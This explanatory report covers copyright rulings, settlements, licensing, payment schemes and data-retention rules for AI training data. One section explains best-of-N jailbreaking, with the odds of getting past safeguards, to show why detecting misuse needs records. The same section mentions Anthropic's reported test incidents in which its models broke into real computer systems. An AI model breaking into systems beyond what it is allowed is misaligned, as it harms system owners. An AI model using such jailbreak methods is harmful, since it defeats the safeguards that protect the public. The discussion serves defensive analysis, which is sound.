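Copyright lets an owner control who copies the way a work is written or drawn, but not who uses the facts and ideas in it. It applies without any agreement, so a novelist can sue a company she has never dealt with. If the owner registered the copyright in time, a US court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful.

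Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, so when Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, it relied largely on its terms of use, which forbid commercial scraping. Such terms bind only those who agreed to them, and federal copyright law overrides some claims based on them. A California judge ruled against X Corp on the copyright ground in 2024.

Privacy law protects information about a person, no matter who owns the text it appears in. It can give people a right to object to the use of their data or to have it erased. It also governs much of what developers may do with users' conversations, but it seldom sets a price for the data.

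Annotators are the only suppliers of training data whom developers routinely pay as individuals, usually through contracting firms. TIME reported in 2023 that one of OpenAI's contracting firms, Sama, paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label violent and sexual text. OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Experts earn far more. Mercor, which supplies doctors, lawyers and other specialists to AI companies, said in October 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. A developer can replace a content labeller much more easily than a cardiologist. Both kinds of worker normally get a single payment for their hours and no share of the model's later earnings.

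### American rulings on fair use

The main defence to a US copyright claim is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Ohio State University Libraries note that purpose and market effect played a large role in both 2025 decisions on large language models.

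In the first, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train Claude on three authors' books and to scan print books that Anthropic had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He compared the authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because one model can help produce an enormous number of competing works. He thought this would usually make training without permission unlawful, an argument now called market dilution. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had offered almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta won. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

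The judges agreed that training was highly transformative, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees a consensus forming on that point. The judges' disagreement about harm to the market for authors' books matters more for payment. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy one copy of a novel and train on it without owing the author anything more, while under Chhabria's the developer may need a licence, at least where authors can show that AI-written books are taking their sales. Neither ruling binds other courts, and both depended on the evidence in the case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out.

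The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote training questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court considered the product as well as the training. Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but found the headnotes easier.

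The court stressed that *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool only returned passages from court opinions. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling has implications for generative AI too. The ruling seems most threatening to AI products that compete with the works they were trained on, such as a chatbot that answers questions about today's news. It is much less clear how the ruling applies to a model that learned some of its English from a novel.

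The largest test is the lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works and that the judge had not ruled by early November. If OpenAI lost and a court counted every work separately, at $750 each, the company would owe $8.1 billion. The US government supports OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side and argued that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. Publishers could still earn a lot under such a ruling, because a chatbot fetches pages every day.

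Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In October the judge appeared open to treating "mash-up" lyrics that Claude wrote as fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). A related complaint covers 21,231 works, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculates that it could in theory bring $3.18 billion. A judge dismissed the claims in November but let the publishers try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

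### European rulings

The EU has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Owners generally have to opt out before they can charge for permission. The form of the opt-out also matters. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets, against a photographer. The website that carried his picture had banned automated copying, but not in a form the court considered machine-readable.

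A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German musicians. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and simple prompts could retrieve them. The court held that memorising the lyrics was itself copying, which the mining exception did not cover.

England's High Court took a different view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in November 2025, holding that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. Developers can therefore avoid some claims by choosing where to train. Both the Munich and London decisions were open to appeal.

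### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion in a settlement for pirating their books. It downloaded them from two pirate libraries, LibGen in June 2021 and PiLiMi in July 2022. Judge Alsup let the copyright owners sue together, but only over the piracy. With 482,460 eligible works, Anthropic risked damages of at least $362 million, and up to $72 billion if a jury found the infringement wilful. After Alsup retired, another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and said the deal provided "meaningful relief", according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

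Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Each work gets the same amount, about $3,000 after fees and costs, regardless of sales. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, these payments were scheduled for the week of November 23, but were held back for works whose owners disagreed about how to divide the money.

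Anthropic had paid in $1.05 billion by then, including $450 million in August. The stock market listing brought forward the last $450 million, which had been due in September 2027. Anthropic must now pay it within 30 days of the listing, by about December 19.

An author whose publisher still holds the rights usually splits the money equally with the publisher, so each gets about $1,100 per book from the first instalment. Educational books have no standard split. The publisher Bloomsbury received £7.2 million ($9.3 million) as its first payment, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). If Bloomsbury received half the instalment for each title, that payment would cover roughly 8,400 books.

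The pirate collections held about seven million copies, but the settlement covers only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration, so many authors got nothing. Some were excluded because their publishers had failed to register their books. Macmillan admitted that this was "largely our mistake" and promised to pay its affected authors what they would have received, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done the same.

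The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, so $3,000 a book is a poor guide to the price of training data. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of print books, many of them used, and authors earn no royalty on used copies. The $1.5 billion settlement equals only eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The settlement will probably make developers more careful about where they get books, but it won't by itself make them pay for the right to train on them.

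### Licences, and who inside them gets paid

Developers buy licences even though a court might let them train for free. A licence protects them from lawsuits, and it can include material behind a paywall, regular updates, and permission to show extracts in answers. Press reports gave these prices when the deals were made:

| Deal | Reported price | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | The company |
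| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | The company |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | The company; users who wrote the posts get nothing |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | Half to the author, who has to agree first |
| *Le Monde* and OpenAI, 2024 | Not published | The newspaper, which passes a quarter to its journalists |

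Reddit's fee comes to about 80 cents a year for each of the 73 million people who used the site daily at the time. The HarperCollins deal is better for individuals because trade authors usually own their copyright and the publisher needed their consent. Newspaper reporters generally don't own what they write for their employer, but the journalists at *Le Monde* get their quarter because they negotiated as a group.

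Academic authors are in a weaker position than novelists, since many sign over their copyright to a journal for nothing. In 2024 the large academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its articles, and some of its authors complained that they learned of the deal from the news. Publishers and authors can also have conflicting interests within a university. A white paper from MIT (2026) describes in-house publishers that hope to sell access to scholarly work for training, and university members who create that work and have their own needs.

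### Data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues, argues that technology companies should treat data as work instead of treating it as a free by-product of their services. Paying people for data might improve its quality and would give those who lost jobs to AI another source of income. The paper also predicts that contributors will need something like a union, because one person's data is worth very little to a company that has everyone else's.

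Collective bargaining works best for people with something new and scarce to sell. If most of the cardiologists who train medical models refused to work for less than $300 an hour, a developer would have trouble replacing them. People whose old blog posts are already in a model have much less power, since withholding their next post would hardly affect the model. Independent contributors who agree on a price may also break US antitrust law, which exempts employees' unions but not ordinary sellers. A court-approved class action avoids this problem. The *Bartz* case worked rather like a collective bargain, though it could only set payment for past conduct.

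### A levy or a dividend

Many European countries charge a small levy on devices that can copy music or films and give the money to collecting societies, which divide it among rights holders. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, has proposed a similar levy on generative AI. A levy doesn't require anyone to prove that a model used a particular song, and it can apply even where training is legal. But collecting societies usually divide the money according to sales or airplay, which favours people who are already successful.

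A data dividend avoids that problem by paying everyone the same. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019. Alaska does something similar with its oil wealth and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, but well under a million people share that money. Training data comes from far more people. Suppose Anthropic had to pay out 10% of its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $1.7 billion:

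| Who shares the $1.7 billion | Amount each |
|---|---|
| A billion people | $1.70 |
| About 270 million American adults | $6.30 |
| Owners of the 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement | About $3,520 per book |

Over four such quarters, each of the billion people would receive $6.80, and some would lose part of it to transfer fees. Yet that quarter's payment would have raised Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter from $567 million to about $2.3 billion. A dividend would matter much more if AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income, but public shareholdings could also spread gains on that scale, without any argument about whose data counts.

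The form of payment could also affect safety decisions. If a company delayed a model, it would still owe contributors a fixed payment, just as Anthropic would still owe its computing bills. A levy on revenue would fall if the delay reduced sales, making waiting slightly cheaper for the developer. But it would also give authors and publishers a financial reason to want an early release, as Microsoft has at OpenAI.

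### Paying by measured contribution

Paying people according to how much their data improved the model sounds fairer. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If contributors join one at a time, each one's Shapley value is the value they add on joining, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented company, trains a model on articles from two newspapers, the Gazette and the Herald, and on a publisher's medical textbooks. The newspapers cover the same events, so a model trained only on newspaper articles earns $60 million whether it uses one paper or both. A model trained only on the textbooks earns $30 million. A model trained on the textbooks and one or both newspapers earns $120 million.

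| Order of joining | Gazette adds | Herald adds | Textbooks add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazette, Herald, textbooks | $60m | $0 | $60m |
| Gazette, textbooks, Herald | $60m | $0 | $60m |
| Herald, Gazette, textbooks | $0 | $60m | $60m |
| Herald, textbooks, Gazette | $0 | $60m | $60m |
| Textbooks, Gazette, Herald | $90m | $0 | $30m |
| Textbooks, Herald, Gazette | $0 | $90m | $30m |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$35m** | **$35m** | **$50m** |

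The averages add up to the full $120 million. A simpler method would give each contributor the amount Larkspur would lose without that contributor. Both newspapers would then get nothing, because either can replace the other, even though Larkspur would lose $90 million if it had neither.

In general, if *v*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on data from a group *S*, and there are *n* contributors, contributor *i* receives

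φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*.

Under this method, contributors receive much less when others supply similar data. If only the Gazette and the textbooks had taken part, the Gazette would have received $75 million. Adding the Herald cuts this to $35 million, even though the Gazette's articles are just as good. Someone whose forum post repeats what a thousand others wrote would get almost nothing.

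It is also impractical at scale. An exact calculation for three contributors requires measuring the value of seven models, one for each possible group, and thirty contributors would require more than a billion models. *Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, introduced ways to estimate the values with much less computation, but tested them on models far smaller than today's. Contributors would also have to trust the developer, which holds both the model and the data. Whoever defines "value" also decides who gets paid. For example, a test of medical questions would favour the textbook publisher over the newspapers. Rough estimates for a few hundred large sources, checked by an outside auditor, seem more realistic than a price for every web page.

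### Who would gain if developers had to pay

Licences mostly do favour large rights holders, as critics of payment object. A developer can sign one contract with News Corp more cheaply than ten thousand contracts with bloggers, and the bloggers can't afford to sue. The *Bartz* settlement was less biased because it paid the same amount for every title, but its registration rule still favoured people with organised publishers. Developers and lawmakers could reduce the bias by requiring publishers to pass on a fixed share of any licence fee to writers, as *Le Monde* and HarperCollins do. That wouldn't help forum users, who have no publisher.

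Licensing costs could also protect the richest developers from competition. Licences costing $1 billion a year would take about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a start-up with sales of $50 million could not pay for them. Defending a lawsuit can also be too expensive. Ross closed its service in 2021, five years before it lost its appeal, and blamed the cost of the case.

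This objection is weaker at the frontier, because the cost of computing already keeps newcomers out. Licence fees would do more harm to universities, small specialist companies and developers that give their models away. EFF, a digital rights group, worries more broadly that treating training as copyright infringement would endanger everyone's freedom to learn from existing works.

A levy on revenue above, say, $1 billion a year would address much of this. It would exempt small companies, leave training legal, and cover revenue from models already trained. A licensing rule that covered only future training would let today's leading companies keep the benefit of material they used for free, while later companies would have to pay for the same material. A company that gives its models away and earns its money elsewhere would escape the levy unless the law also counted that other revenue.

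## Rules on users' data

Chatbot users also supply training data, and developers rarely pay them for it. Company terms and privacy law determine how long a developer keeps users' conversations, who can read them and whether the developer may train on them. These rules also affect safety, because a company that keeps no records will struggle to notice someone using its model to prepare a cyberattack.

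### What happens to a conversation

Suppose a nurse asks the chatbot of Larkspur AI, the invented company, to help write a letter to a patient. Larkspur stores the chat. Software called a classifier checks the chat for signs of misuse, and an employee or contractor may read it if the classifier flags something. Some companies also have people read a sample of ordinary chats to rate the answers.

If the terms allow it, Larkspur may later train a model on the letter, usually after trying to remove names. Deleting the chat removes the stored copy but not what a model has already learned from it, so the nurse has to refuse this use before training starts.

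Developers treat people with personal accounts very differently from businesses. Some businesses get zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. The Google and Meta rows describe terms in force in late 2025.

| Service | Does the company train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
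| OpenAI, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Security and legal duties |
| OpenAI, business | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days for misuse logs in the API, its service for software developers; zero for eligible customers | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic, personal | If the user allows it | Five years with training, otherwise 30 days | Flagged content, up to two years |
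| Anthropic, business | Only with explicit permission | 30 days by default on its Fable and Mythos models; zero for eligible customers on older models | Flagged content, up to two years |
| Google, Gemini app | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with saved activity off | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to three years |
| Google, paid Gemini API | No | 55 days, to check for misuse | Staff may read flagged content |
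| Meta AI, personal | Yes, though Europeans can object | No fixed period; users can delete chats | Staff or contractors may read chats |
| Meta, business | Not on prompts sent through its Llama API | Nothing, if the customer runs a downloaded Llama model itself | None in that case |

AI companies usually train on personal users' chats unless the user opts out, but on a business's data only if the business opts in. Businesses have lawyers and can take a large contract elsewhere. In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see, though not at first in the EU or the UK.

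AI companies usually keep some data even from customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for these customers, according to *Claude Fable 5's 30-Day Retention*, a post on a site for software developers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

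### Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms

Anthropic used to have one of the stricter policies for personal accounts. Under an earlier version of its *Data input controls and audit*, it trained on conversations from these accounts only if a user volunteered them or its safety systems flagged them. It deleted the conversations within 90 days, and later shortened that limit to 30 days.

In August 2025 Anthropic asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a deadline of October 8, after which people had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep new and resumed chats for five years if users agreed, and for the existing 30 days if they refused. It promised not to use deleted conversations in future training, and it exempted business, government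 and education customers from the change.

Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make the systems that detect scams and abuse more accurate. The second reason is plausible, since a classifier trained on more ordinary chats should raise fewer false alarms. But Anthropic could already train its safety systems on flagged conversations, so better detection alone doesn't explain why it wanted everyone's coding sessions.

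For *Anthropic users face a new choice*, Loizos (2025) asked Anthropic what had prompted the change, and the company referred her to its announcement. A more commercial explanation is that OpenAI and Google were already training on their users' chats and Anthropic wanted the same kind of data.

Critics objected mostly to how Anthropic asked for consent. The pop-up had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "on", so a hurried user could agree without noticing. The newsletter article *Anthropic Privacy Update* pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission had earlier warned AI companies against obscuring the details of such changes. Anthropic could have learned what its users wanted by leaving the switch off, but far fewer would probably have agreed.

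The longer storage also creates a risk. Five years is about 60 times as long as 30 days, so if someone chats at a steady rate and never deletes anything, a thief or a court could eventually reach about 60 times as many of their chats.

### Why detecting misuse takes records

Some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that checks each message separately and keeps no record of it will miss this pattern, which is only detectable by comparing the messages.

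A company could catch the crudest version by counting refusals without keeping any text. Counting works much less well against someone who spreads a hacking campaign over several accounts and weeks and disguises each step as routine work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes steal a business's login details, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. These are good reasons to keep records for a while, but they support keeping them for 7 or 90 days about as well as for 30.

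Investigators can also use records to work out what went wrong after an incident, if they have access to them. In 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and it said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented them. The US congressman Greg Casar replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim "while you withhold the logs". The incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests, so protecting customers' conversations would be a weak reason to withhold the logs.

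### The 30-day rule for Fable

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required every business using the model to let it store their conversations for 30 days, including businesses with zero-retention agreements. The rule covers all Mythos-class models, Anthropic's most capable, on every cloud that sells them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

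Banks, hospitals and law firms still had a problem, because their rules often restrict who may hold or see their clients' information. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

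In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that its business could suffer unless rivals adopted something similar. Its prospectus also discusses the problem. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, along with customers' dislike of some of its other models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed.

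Catching misuse can cost revenue too. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). At third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, that would be roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. Much of it may have come from customers whose violations were fairly harmless. But a company that looks harder for misuse will find more paying customers it ought to remove, which gives it a financial reason not to look.

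#### OpenAI's answer and Anthropic's retreat

On August 19, OpenAI promised that eligible business customers could use its most advanced models with zero data retention. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its policy.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the 30 days of records but lets customers store them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23 businesses could keep prompts and replies on their own servers. Anthropic had worked on the system with more than 100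 customers, including large US banks, so it can't have been only a reaction to OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI was testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. In both systems, software looks for patterns across many conversations without showing the conversations to the developer's staff. They differ mainly in who learns of a suspected attack. Anthropic sends its warnings to the customer, whose employees investigate. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets a label with the problem's type and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

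Anthropic's version should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's password, since the bank wants to stop the attack, but badly if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic reduces this danger by choosing who is eligible and by keeping its real-time classifiers on all traffic. It also reserves the right, in *Covered Models*, to withdraw temporary zero retention in response to misuse. Both developers' software must still read the conversations to check them. When the developers announced these systems, neither had published an independent audit of its design.

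The episode is evidence on the racing objection, that rivals will cancel out one company's caution. Anthropic adopted a costly safeguard, and within ten weeks its main rival, OpenAI, was advertising that its customers didn't need to accept one like it. But Anthropic changed the safeguard instead of dropping it, and OpenAI began testing its own way to detect attacks across many conversations. If both systems work, commercial pressure will have increased privacy with little loss of safety. Outsiders could check this by running simulated attacks through the old and new arrangements and comparing how many each detects.

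The 30-day rule still doesn't cover misuse of older models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which are subject to the rule.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's promise to delete users' data. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users who were not involved in the case.

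The order covered personal accounts and many business users of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In January 2026, a court upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Zero-retention customers were protected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. No internal rule about who may read stored chats can give the same protection. This protection is hard to reconcile with misuse detection, because records that could reveal an attack could also end up in a lawsuit. Storing the records on the customer's servers may help, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could order their release in a case against the AI company.

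### Laws on disclosing training data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty took effect in August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. On a standard form, they report the main public datasets, the approximate amounts of text, images and other material, and the most heavily used websites, which for a large company means the top 10% by amount of content collected. They also report whether they trained on users' conversations. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

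California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system offered to Californians. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developers bought or licensed it. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets.

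These laws help authors and privacy campaigners more than they help people trying to judge a model's safety. A novelist can learn that a developer used a particular collection of books. A biosecurity researcher would want to know whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more contagious, but the EU form covers measures to remove illegal content, and such papers are usually legal. Even a complete list of sources wouldn't show what a model can do, because that also depends on later training and the tools it can use. Letting independent testers search the training data in confidence would help much more and put fewer trade secrets at risk.

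### Does user data give large developers a lasting advantage?

A developer with many users sees which answers people accept, which they complain about and which tasks they abandon. It can train on this data to build a better model, which attracts more users. If that cycle were strong enough, new companies could never catch up.

In September 2025, the judge in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly ordered the company to share some of its data on users' searches with qualified competitors.

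For AI models, more data of the same kind soon becomes less valuable. Suppose a developer wants to know what percentage of users prefer one answer to another. With 10,000 comparisons, it can estimate this to within about 1 point. With a million, it can estimate it to within about 0.1 point, so a hundred times as much data improves the precision by less than 1 point. Large developers have a bigger advantage on rare tasks. If a task comes up once in a million conversations, a company with 10 million conversations a month sees it 10 times, while a company with a billion sees it 1,000 times.

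Anthropic's history is the best evidence that training on users' data doesn't give a company a decisive advantage. It reached the frontier before the autumn of 2025 with very little training on customers' chats, and it still can't train on its business customers' data without their permission, though they provide most of its revenue. Developers have other sources of training data, since they can pay experts to write examples or train models on problems with checkable answers. Yet Anthropic evidently thought users' chats were valuable enough to justify an unpopular change. User data probably helps a company that already has computing power and skilled staff but doesn't replace either.

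Chat histories may also protect large companies, because an assistant that has a record of three years of someone's work is more useful to that person than a better model without that record. European law makes switching easier by giving people a right to move the data they have provided from one service to another.

Shareholders gain most directly from training on users' data because they own the improved model. Users also gain if the model works better, but those who refuse to share their chats get the same model as those who agree. One person's chats barely affect the model, so a user loses almost nothing by refusing. Companies therefore have a strong reason to turn sharing on by default.

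This gives a developer another reason to release a model early. If Larkspur holds a model back for six months, it loses six months of sales and user conversations, and a rival may collect those conversations instead. A limited release to a few thousand volunteers would give Larkspur some of that data while the safety tests continue.
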